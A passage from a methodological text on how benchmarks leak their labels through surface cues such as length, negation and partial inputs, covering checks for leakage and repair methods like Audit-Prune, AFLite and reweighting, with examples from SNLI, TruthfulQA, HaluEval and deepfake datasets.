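| Entailment | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Neutral | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Contradiction | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5 |

They conclude that length doesn't seem to distinguish the classes. The evidence would be stronger if they also reported the spread of the lengths and the score of a length-only classifier, but a gap of 0.4 words would probably help a classifier very little.

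A simple word-based classifier that saw only the hypotheses labelled 62.6% of the test items correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, although by the travel group's reasoning a system would then have to understand the medical notes to do well. When Herlihy and Rudinger gave the same type of classifier the premises as well, its score fell to 51%. Each premise comes with one hypothesis of each class, so its words don't help predict the label unless the classifier can relate them to the hypothesis.

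The physicians' writing habits explain much of the leak. Herlihy and Rudinger defined three of them and counted how often the resulting pairs belonged to each class:

| Habit | Example | Most common class | Share in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a specific term with a general one | "antibiotic" for "clindamycin" | Entailment | 45.2% |
| Suggesting a likely cause | a drug overdose, for a patient in an altered mental state | Neutral | 57.8% |
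| Claiming that all is well | "normal heart rhythm" | Contradiction | 83.8% |

Few intensive-care patients have normal findings, so a hypothesis that calls something normal usually contradicts the premise, whatever the premise is. None of these habits requires a longer or shorter sentence, which may be why the lengths are so similar.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, describe a more extreme case in benchmarks where a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and has to name the step where it went wrong. One set has 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, each with 30 steps and one planted error. The benchmark's makers planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the steps after the error contain no reasoning text. As a result, picking the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of the runs. A check of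 step position alone can miss this shortcut, because a rule that picks one of the last two steps is right only twice.

### Cues that appear only in the whole item

Withholding the premise exposed the leak in MedNLI, but a score of 33% would not have shown that the dataset was free of leaks. Some cues appear only when both parts of an item are present. To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues modified SNLI by adding one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

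| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column of the table contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A classifier that receives both code words can learn the table and ignore the sentences.

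Nobody would add code words to a real benchmark, but ordinary words can have the same effect. Suppose a system receives a question and an answer and must decide whether the answer is correct. To make sure that the style of an answer can't reveal the label, the author uses correct answers to other questions as the wrong answers:

| Question | Answer | Words in common | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do beavers eat? | Beavers eat bark. | 2 | Correct |
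| What do beavers eat? | Owls nest in trees. | 0 | Wrong |
| Where do owls nest? | Owls nest in trees. | 2 | Correct |
| Where do owls nest? | Beavers eat bark. | 0 | Wrong |

Each question $q$ appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Each answer $a$ is correct once and wrong once. Therefore

$$p(\text{correct} \mid q) = p(\text{correct} \mid a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and no classifier that receives only one half can beat 50%, however powerful it is. The same goes for the length of the answer, its negations and anything else one could measure in it. Yet the rule "correct if question and answer share a word" labels all four items correctly, without any knowledge of beavers. It would also accept "Beavers eat fish", which is false. The author's precaution against one leak has created another, because answers taken from other questions are usually off topic.

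Real datasets have weaker cues of this kind. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) contains about 18,000 Indonesian inference pairs, most of them written by computer science students. In the students' test set, about 17% of the words in a typical entailed hypothesis don't occur in the premise, compared with 25% for contradictions and 38% for neutral hypotheses. A classifier without the premise can't compute this share. Mahendra and colleagues don't report how well a rule based on this share would do.

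Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the original SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding a single word from the premise, its last noun, raised this to 74.6%, which closed 15% of the gap to a perfect score. For example, the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" contradicts the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only classifier labeled this pair an entailment, but the classifier that also received the word "camera" labeled it correctly, probably because people in the training captions smile at cameras.

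Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word, "camera", looks useless to a human reader. The term seems slightly too strong, because people tend to smile for photographs, which makes "camera" weak evidence against crying. But a classifier that relies on the word doesn't determine whether this boy is smiling.

### Should any single feature predict the label?

Nobody can list every cue in advance, so a general standard would help. One candidate is Gardner and colleagues' condition for competency problems, that no single feature may predict the label, even if the link is a natural one. A length check would then be a small part of a test covering thousands of features, of which "longer than ten words" is one.

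Take a feature that occurs $n$ times. Let $\hat p$ be the share of those occurrences with a particular label, and $p_0$ the share expected if the feature carried no information. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

SNLI has three equally common labels, so $p_0$ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in the corpus and allowed at most a 1% chance of even one false alarm, which requires a $z$ of about 5. A word with 100 occurrences counts as an artifact if more than about 57% of them have the same label. For a word with 10,000 occurrences, the threshold is about 36%.

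By this standard, SNLI has very many artifacts. The words with the strongest statistical link to the neutral class are "for" and "to", which are so common that even a slight imbalance is detectable. To test whether such words affect a trained model, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input. On average, the model's probability for a class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that class than for the 50 least linked to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

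As with the tests on average length, the result depends on dataset size. Suppose 40% of a word's occurrences are in neutral hypotheses. The word passes with 300 occurrences, where $z$ is about 2.4, but fails with 3,000, where $z$ is about 7.7.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard treats very different cues alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

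Eisenstein also shows how unnatural a dataset would have to be to meet the standard. Consider four kinds of statement about food:

| | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | was delicious | wasn't disappointing |
| Negative | was disappointing | wasn't delicious |

If positive and negative statements are equally common, "delicious" and "wasn't" can both be uninformative about the label only if the four combinations of "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing" are equally common too. Half of all satisfied customers would have to write things like "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Even in such a dataset, changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse the label, so a feature that predicts nothing by itself can still matter a great deal. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are a problem requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language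 Alike?*, also from 2022, similarly argues that features on which the label depends are more common in language tasks than accidental ones.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that requiring no single word to predict the label is too weak a standard, and that a stronger version would be impossible to meet. In its example, a training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes. But a program can still memorise the pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive will misread "not very good".

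A benchmark's designers could require that pairs of words, as well as single words, carry no information about the label, then extend this to groups of three, and so on. But once the requirement covers every combination up to the length of the longest text, even a complete text no longer predicts its label, so there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether stopping at some intermediate group size would remove all the shortcuts and keep the information needed to learn the task.

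They also doubt that finding such a level would be desirable. People understand each other partly by relying on defaults, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data in which gifts please and upset people equally often could not learn this default. The objection is weaker for test data, because a model can learn the default elsewhere. But a test on which defaults never help would still miss part of what people do when they understand a text.

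Much of this disagreement goes away for length. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer without changing whether it is true, so length is usually more like "pizza" than "amazing". Even someone who rejects the general standard can therefore reasonably ask that length not predict the label on most tasks. Negation is harder to judge because it can change the label, as the debate over TruthfulQA's answers showed.

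### Leaks in part of a dataset

A check on the whole dataset can miss a leak within parts of it. Suppose the travel group recorded half of the speakers in each class in one room and the other half in a second room. In the first room, accounts of real trips last 20 seconds and invented ones last 30, and in the second room the durations are reversed. Across all 200 recordings, the two classes have the same distribution of durations, so a length-only classifier scores 50%. But a system that recognises the room by its echo can use duration to label every recording correctly.

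Xu and Gao found a leak that is concentrated in one part of AFTraj, another benchmark on failed runs. It has 108 failures with a planted error and 55 that agents made on their own. They compared GPT-4.1, which could read all the steps so far, with a classifier that saw only the words of the current step and so couldn't check it against earlier ones:

| Failures | Words of the current step | GPT-4.1 |
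|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural errors | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two are tied overall only because about two thirds of the failures have planted errors. The overall score reveals a leak, since always choosing the fourth step gets 25.8%, but it doesn't show that the leak is mostly in the planted errors or that the classifier does badly on natural ones. The subject of the task may explain some of the difference, because all the coding failures have planted errors. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 failures in tasks that involve acting in an environment or using tools, the classifier's gap between planted and natural errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance in such a small sample.

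Checking subgroups separately is worthwhile, but each result is less precise. With 100 recordings per class, the 95% interval for an AUC near 0.5 extends about 0.08 to each side. With 50 per class in each of the two rooms, it extends about 0.11. If the group divided its data by ten interviewers, each with ten recordings per class, it would extend about 0.26, and a result near 0.5 could hide a large leak. It makes sense to choose a few subgroups in advance, such as those based on the items' source or how they were produced.

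### New data

A pass also applies only to the data checked. Besides the students' test set, IndoNLI has an expert test set, which five of its authors wrote to include harder kinds of inference. Mahendra and colleagues trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the students' items. The best one scored 59.8% on the students' test set and 46.0% on the expert set, where always choosing the most common class scores about 35%.

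They take the lower score as evidence that the experts' items contain fewer artifacts, but warn that these items may have different artifacts, which a classifier trained on the students' writing would not have learned. The 46.0% therefore measures how well the students' habits predict the experts' labels. The experts' own habits might predict those labels better, which could be tested by training a classifier on one part of the experts' test set and scoring it on another.

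The published word counts suggest that one cue remains, the word "tidak" ("not"). It occurs 329 times in the experts' hypotheses, and 205 of those occurrences (62%) are in contradictions, compared with 80% in the students' items. The link is weaker in the experts' items, but it is still very unlikely to be chance, because the statistic of Gardner and colleagues gives a $z$ of about 11.

A passed check also gives no assurance about items added later. If the travel group hires new interviewers next year, the old check does not cover their recordings.

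### Remembered answers

A model can also do well on a benchmark by memorising it, without any shortcut that generalises from one item to another. If the travel group puts its recordings and labels online and a developer later trains a model on them, the model may remember which recording has which label. It could then score 100% even if the recordings were all the same length, no single feature predicted the label, and every partial-input baseline scored at chance. It could do so even if the group had assigned the labels at random.

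The checks can't detect memorisation because they look for patterns shared by many items, and a model can memorise labels that follow no pattern. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a model could have memorised answers in their cleaned version of TruthfulQA. They removed pairs until six surface measures had an AUC of only 0.528, but the remaining questions and answers were already public. Testing the model on newly written items of the same kind is a better way to look for memorisation, provided the new items are about as difficult as the old ones.

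### Wording the claim

A length check is still worthwhile. It needs no new labels or large models, and anyone with the dataset can run it in a few minutes. A check before HaluEval's release would have shown that a single length cut-off labels 93% of its question-answering items correctly.

A failed check is also decisive evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how much other models rely on that leak. Srikanth and Rudinger chose 300 SNLI items that a model could label without the premise, or from the words alone. They edited the premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model trained on SNLI still labeled 76% to 90% of the edited items correctly for five of the six kinds of label change, so it was mostly using the premise. For changes from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% right.

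Xu and Gao got the opposite result with models trained on the text-game runs. These models found nearly all the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

A passed check is useful if it comes with a bound on leakage. For the cleaned TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.503 to 0.557 for the AUC. They add that a low AUC limits only the leakage that their six measures can capture in the answers, and doesn't show that the dataset is free of leaks. Someone deciding whether to use the benchmark can conclude that the kinds of style those measures capture won't help a system much, but the claim that the task requires understanding goes far beyond what anyone has tested.

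The travel group could replace its own sentence with something like this, where the figures for the separate rooms are as invented as the rest:

We trained a decision tree on word count, sentence count, duration and speaking time. In five-fold cross-validation on 200 recordings by 200 speakers, it had an AUC of 0.52 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.60). In the two recording rooms separately, the AUC was 0.50 and 0.54, each with an interval of about ±0.11. It is therefore unlikely that the recordings contain a strong length cue that a decision tree can find, but they may contain a weak one. We did not test word choice, pauses or background noise, and we have not checked recordings from other speakers or rooms. The recordings were not public before this release, but models trained after it may have memorised the labels.

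## Repairing a benchmark that leaks its labels

The best way to repair a leak depends on how it arose. If an assistant left two seconds of silence around the invented trips and the travel group still has the original files, the group can cut all 200 recordings again by one rule and lose nothing. If people who invent a trip simply say less, the group has to change which accounts it keeps, what they contain, or how it scores the answers. All of these changes have costs:

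| Remedy | What it preserves | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling length during collection | The task and its range of topics | Natural wording, if writers pad or squeeze |
| Keeping only items of similar length | Wording and labels | Dataset size, and how typical the items are |
| Cutting texts or trimming recordings | The number of items | Content near the cut |
| Rewriting items | The number of items and their topics | Labels, which somebody has to check again |
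| Pruning the items that leak most | Wording and labels | Dataset size, the mix of topics and the share of easy items |
| Changing the answer format | The questions | Simple scoring, and comparison with older results |

### Controlling length during collection

Asking a language model for a certain length often doesn't work. Godghase, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Chatbot from Human*, took more than 750,000 human-written paragraphs from the how-to website wikiHow and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each, given the topic and length of the original. ChatGPT's paragraphs still averaged 82 words, compared with 69 for the human ones. The gap within pairs is probably larger, because ChatGPT sometimes answered with several paragraphs, and its total output comes to about 96 words for each human paragraph.

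It is safer to measure every new item and reject those that break the rule. Namjoo and colleagues did this when they built their test with reversed cues, in which the false answers have the style of true ones. They told a language model how many words, negations and hedges each answer should have, then checked the results with a program, which rejected 61 of 240 pairs even though the instructions were detailed. The same method could keep the items in two classes equally long.

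Gururangan and colleagues suggest encouraging crowd workers to use a wider range of strategies, and running a simple classifier during collection to flag items that follow overused patterns. This would also help if a length rule replaced one giveaway with another. For example, a worker who has to lengthen an entailment may pad it with the same few phrases every time.

### Keeping only items of similar length

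Godghase and colleagues also tried matching lengths afterwards by keeping only pairs in which the two texts differed by fewer than 15 words. This left 292,604 paragraphs, about a sixth of the total. They then trained classifiers on about 30 measures of style, such as the share of verbs. The best classifiers on the full data were right about 96% of the time, while the best on the matched data made no mistakes on the test set.

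Length therefore did not explain why the two sources were easy to tell apart. It is less clear why accuracy rose, which surprised the researchers. Pairs of similar length may also be more alike in other ways, making the remaining differences stand out more. Even with matched lengths, a dataset can be very easy to classify by style.

A limit of 15 words doesn't guarantee equal lengths either. If ChatGPT's text were exactly ten words longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass, and anyone who saw both texts could pick out ChatGPT's by its length. A stricter method is to sort all the items into narrow length bands and keep equal numbers from each class in every band. With two equally large classes whose length distributions are $p$ and $q$, the share of items that survives is

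$$\sum_{\ell}\min\big(p(\ell),\,q(\ell)\big) = 1-\mathrm{TV},$$

which is the overlap of the two distributions. Matching the Amazon reviews, with their overlap of 92%, would cost 8% of the data. Matching HaluEval's questions, with an overlap of at most 13%, would cost at least 87%.

The items that remain may also be atypical. HaluEval's false answers are much longer than its correct ones, so a length-matched subset would consist largely of unusually long correct answers and unusually short false ones. The long correct answers may come from questions that ask for an explanation rather than just a name. A detector's score on that subset would be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary questions.

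### Cutting, rewriting and adding items

Cutting texts to a fixed limit makes them equal in length only if every text is at least that long. The 50-word limit on Urdu news items failed because many real items were already shorter. Cutting all items to the length of the shortest would work, but it could remove the evidence that a system needs to classify them.

Trimming silence from recordings usually takes less work, but it is easy to leave some behind. On FakeAVCeleb, trimming only the start leaves the silence at the end, which separates real from fake almost perfectly. Trimming can also create a new artifact. When Smeu and colleagues removed the opening silence from videos, they rounded each cut up to a whole number of video frames and cut the picture as well. If they had removed only the 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence from the soundtrack, the fakes' sound would have run slightly ahead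 of the picture.

Rewriting keeps every item but can change what it claims. In the first batch of reversed-cue questions, the language model was told to write false answers that sounded negative, but it sometimes denied the misconception, which made the answer true. Namjoo and colleagues changed the instructions and had a second model compare each restyled false answer with a plain version. The second model found a changed claim in 40 of the 111 pairs they kept from later batches. In one rejected example, the claim that Napoleon was extremely short became a claim that no soldier was shorter. A changed claim can still be false, so the researchers kept the 40 pairs and checked the labels of all pairs against written sources. Edits that only adjust length would probably change fewer claims, but someone would still have to check them.

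Another option is to add items. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe how the makers of VQA2.0, a set of questions about images, gave each question a second image with a different answer. A system that ignores the images gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. This keeps all the original items, but finding suitable counterparts takes a lot of work.

### Changing the answer format

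Some leaks exist only because a system chooses between given answers. Chandak and colleagues, whose small model often picked the right option without seeing the question, propose answer matching, in which the system writes its own answer and a language model checks whether that answer agrees with a reference. This removes the options, along with any differences in style that reveal the right one.

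Answer matching makes scores depend on the judge. If the judge favours long answers, length becomes a cue again, this time in the scoring. Some questions, such as "Which of these is largest?", can't be converted to this format because they need their options.

A smaller change of format may be insufficient. Reducing TruthfulQA to two options per question removed the odd-one-out trick but not the negations.

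### Audit-Prune, step by step

Namjoo and colleagues repaired the two-option TruthfulQA by deleting question-answer pairs. Their method, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Compute the six surface measures for every answer and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is true.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the overall difference between true and false answers.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
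4. Refit the classifier on the remaining pairs and recompute its cross-validated AUC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the AUC is at or below a target, here 0.53.
6. Go through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC at or below the target. Repeat this until a full pass restores nothing.

The score of pair $i$ is

$$b_i=\sum_{f=1}^{6}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f>0\}$$

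Here $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for measure $f$. For pair $i$, $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value on that measure minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average for all true answers minus the average for all false answers, in the same units. The last factor is 1 if $\Delta z_{i,f}$ and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

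Take an invented pair for the question "What happens if you swallow an apple seed?" The true answer is "Nothing happens to you" and the false one is "A little apple tree grows inside your stomach". Neither answer hedges or repeats a word, and both have an average word length of 4.75 letters, so three of the six measures don't differ. For the other three, suppose the standard deviations and weights are as follows:

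| Measure | True minus false | Standard deviation | $\Delta z$ | Weight | Same direction as dataset? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | +1 | 0.4 | +2.5 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Number of negations | +1 | 0.5 | +2.0 | 0.8 | Yes | 1.6 |
| Word count | −4 | 4 | −1.0 | 0.1 | No | 0 |

The pair's score is 2.1, all of it from negation. Word count adds nothing because true answers in TruthfulQA are slightly longer on average, while the true answer in this pair is shorter. The method doesn't lower the pair's score for this, even though the pair counteracts part of the leak. Restoring pairs at the end can partly make up for that.

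Audit-Prune keeps some pairs that contain a negation. A pair whose false answer contains the negation scores zero on the negation measure, and keeping it helps offset the more common pairs whose true answer contains the negation.

Refitting matters because each removal changes what the remaining pairs have in common. When Namjoo and colleagues computed the scores only once and removed pairs in the resulting order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

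### What was left of TruthfulQA

Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUC of the six measures fell from 0.715 to 0.528.

Namjoo and colleagues ran 14 open models on both versions to check whether the smaller benchmark still ranks them in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.915 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.99), where 1 would mean the same order. Removing pairs at random also changes the order a little, and 8% of 50 random subsets of the same size had a lower correlation. The cleaned benchmark therefore preserves the original order about as well as a random subset would. This doesn't show whether it ranks the models more accurately, because a good repair should change the order if some models had benefited more from style than others.

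The pruning affected some topics much more than others:

| Category | Pairs kept | Category | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1 of 10 | Misconceptions | 78 of 100 |
| Nutrition | 3 of 16 | History | 19 of 24 |
| Superstitions | 6 of 22 | Advertising | 12 of 13 |
| Myths and fairytales | 6 of 21 | Misinformation | 6 of 6 |

Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad because every category kept at least one pair, but a single question about politics barely tests that topic. The loss of 16 questions about superstitions also matters for a benchmark of common false beliefs. "Nothing happens" is often the correct answer to a question about a superstition, so removing the cue also removes a typical part of the task. Anyone who publishes scores on the 476 remaining pairs should treat those pairs as a separate benchmark.

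### AFLite and filtering by predictability

Unlike Audit-Prune, the earlier filter AFLite doesn't require somebody to choose the measures. In the method described in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), a language model first turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding. AFLite then splits the data at random many times, training a simple classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels of the other. An item's predictability is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable items and repeats the process with the rest.

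Namjoo and colleagues adapted it to TruthfulQA's answers and compared subsets of 476 pairs:

| How the pairs were chosen | AUC of the six measures | Rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| At random | 0.715 | 0.945 |

Random removal does not reduce the leak, as expected, and AFLite removes about half of it. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it used this same AUC to decide when to stop. A test with a classifier based on embeddings might favour AFLite.

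AFLite removes items whose labels are predictable, so it can also remove items that are merely easy. On a filtered version of SNLI, the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and that of a version given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have discarded genuinely easy examples. The hypotheses alone give accuracy well above the 33% expected by chance, so the filtered dataset still leaks its labels.

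Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to four test sets, using embeddings from 18 models. AFLite kept a disproportionate number of items whose labels annotators disagreed about. The ranking of models depended on which model's embeddings were used for filtering, and a model tended to do especially badly on items filtered with its own. After MultiNLI was filtered with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before. When all scores are so close to chance, small differences can change the ranking.

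These problems are less serious for training data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on shared words. The model scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% when trained on all of SNLI and 56.6% when trained on a random third.

### Checking that a filter removed the right items

On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and objects in videos, removing leaks should lower a model's score more without the video than with it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* uses this criterion, which is better than looking for any drop in scores because removing easy items lowers scores too.

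More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", for example. Using filters written by hand for each type of question, the researchers removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They then tested a model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions:

| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

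Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the improvement depended on the choice of questions. An automatic method, which removes the most predictable questions in batches and refits after each batch, did worse, with differences of 14.1 to 14.7.

The hand-written filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore released the result as a separate benchmark and advise against using it as a direct replacement.

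### The test with reversed cues

Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether training on the cleaned TruthfulQA makes classifiers less dependent on style. They retrained the nine classifiers that they had trained on all 790 pairs, using random sets of 476 pairs and the cleaned set of 476. They again tested the classifiers on the 131 questions with reversed cues, where chance is 50%.

| Classifier built on | All 790 | Random 476 | Cleaned 476 | Significant gain over all 790? |
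|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | Yes |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | Yes |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | Yes |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% | No |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% | No |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | No |
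| Six surface measures | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly, though two of those five still scored below 50%. Namjoo and colleagues say the other four typically did well already. That fits BGE-Multi-Gemma2 better than Qwen2.5 0.5B, which stayed close to chance. With only 131 questions, the test would also miss a gain of a few points. All nine did at least slightly better after training on the cleaned pairs than after training on random sets of equal size, so the overall benefit is probably real.

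The classifier trained on six surface measures still got every question wrong, even though those measures barely predict the label in its training data. This can happen because the classifier chooses whichever answer scores higher, however small the difference. If a slight preference for negations survives the pruning, it can decide every question in a test where all the false answers contain several negations. So an AUC near 0.5 on the cleaned data doesn't mean that a classifier trained on that data ignores style.

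On the 131 naturally written questions, none of the nine classifiers changed significantly, so the cleaning did no detectable harm there.

### Filtering can create new artifacts

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that deleting the easy items from SNLI might replace one artifact with another. Suppose the word "no" occurs in 80 contradictions, 10 entailments and 10 neutral hypotheses, and a classifier labels all 100 as contradictions. A filter then removes the 80 contradictions as easy because the classifier got them right. Now "no" never occurs in a contradiction, and a new classifier can learn that the word rules out that label.

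Refitting after each removal guards against this, because the new classifier would find the reversed pattern. But Audit-Prune can find only patterns in its six measures. A good test for leaks it missed would be to fine-tune a language model on the options alone, like the one that scored 83% before the repair, and test it on the 476 pairs. Namjoo and colleagues don't report this result. Adding more measures could catch more leaks, but they warn that the pruning might then overfit and remove pairs because of chance patterns.

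Using a stronger model as the filter doesn't fully solve the problem either. HellaSwag replaced wrong endings that a classifier could easily reject, yet Chandak and colleagues' small model later chose the right ending 87% of the time from the options alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which better models solve each filtered dataset, so its successors need harsher filters. A filter that can do the task properly will also remove items that have no shortcut.

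Gururangan and colleagues also warn that easy items can be valid. A dog is an animal, so a model should learn that "a dog is running" entails "an animal is running". The problem is that such items are too common in one class, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the patterns across classes instead of deleting the items.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, do this with weights. They estimate the probability $P(y\mid h)$ of the label $y$ from the hypothesis $h$ alone and give each training item the weight

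$$w=\frac{1}{P(y\mid h)}$$

If 90 of 100 hypotheses about sleeping men are contradictions, 5 are entailments and 5 are neutral, the weights are 1.11, 20 and 20. Each class then has a total weight of 100, and a hypothesis about sleeping men no longer predicts the label. Zhang and colleagues limit the largest weights because a small error in a low probability changes the weight a lot.

The benefits were uneven. With a moderate limit, a model trained on SNLI dropped from 87.0% to 78.9% on SNLI, where the artifacts help. It gained less than a point on each of two datasets made differently. A model trained on MultiNLI gained 7.4 points on one of those two, where the hypothesis patterns it had learned were misleading. Weighting keeps all the items but can give a few rare ones a lot of influence.

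### Training only on real recordings

Smeu and colleagues propose changing the detector rather than the data. A detector can learn that silence means "fake" only if its training data include labelled fakes, so they trained theirs, AVH-Align, on real videos alone.

AVH-Align first converts the sound and the picture at each moment into numbers, using a network pretrained on talking faces. It then learns to pick the video frame that belongs to a given moment of sound from about 30 neighbouring frames. In a manipulated video, the sound and the lips tend to match less well, so a poor match counts as a sign of a fake. For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised version with the same features on both real and fake videos from AV-Deepfake1M. These are the AUCs on that dataset:

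| Training | Original test videos | Opening silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Real and fake videos | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| Real videos only | 85.9% | 83.5% |

The supervised version loses its advantage once the silence at the start is trimmed. In the examples that Smeu and colleagues plot, it always marks the first frame as fake and gives the manipulated part a much lower score. The supervised detector trained on AV-Deepfake1M also did worse on the trimmed videos of FakeAVCeleb, with an AUC of 70.8%, compared with 94.6% for AVH-Align. A supervised version trained on FakeAVCeleb reached 99.2% on those videos, but FakeAVCeleb has other leaks that trimming the start doesn't remove.

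Training only on real videos keeps a detector from learning the shortcut, but detectors that use it still score higher on the benchmark. On the official AV-Deepfake1M test set, the supervised version scored 99.9%, a rule based only on the opening silence scored 98.4%, and AVH-Align scored 85.2%. Someone choosing a detector by these scores would wrongly pick the supervised version.

AVH-Align can also respond to differences in processing. Smeu and colleagues note that separating a video's sound from its picture and recombining them can shift them slightly out of sync, even in unmanipulated parts. If only the fakes in a dataset went through this step, the shift is another artifact, and a mismatch detector can pick it up without training on any fakes. For the same reason, it might misclassify a real video as fake if the sound is slightly out of sync. The method also needs a property that real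 items share and fakes lack. In video, the sound matches the lips, but true stories in the travel group have no obvious equivalent.
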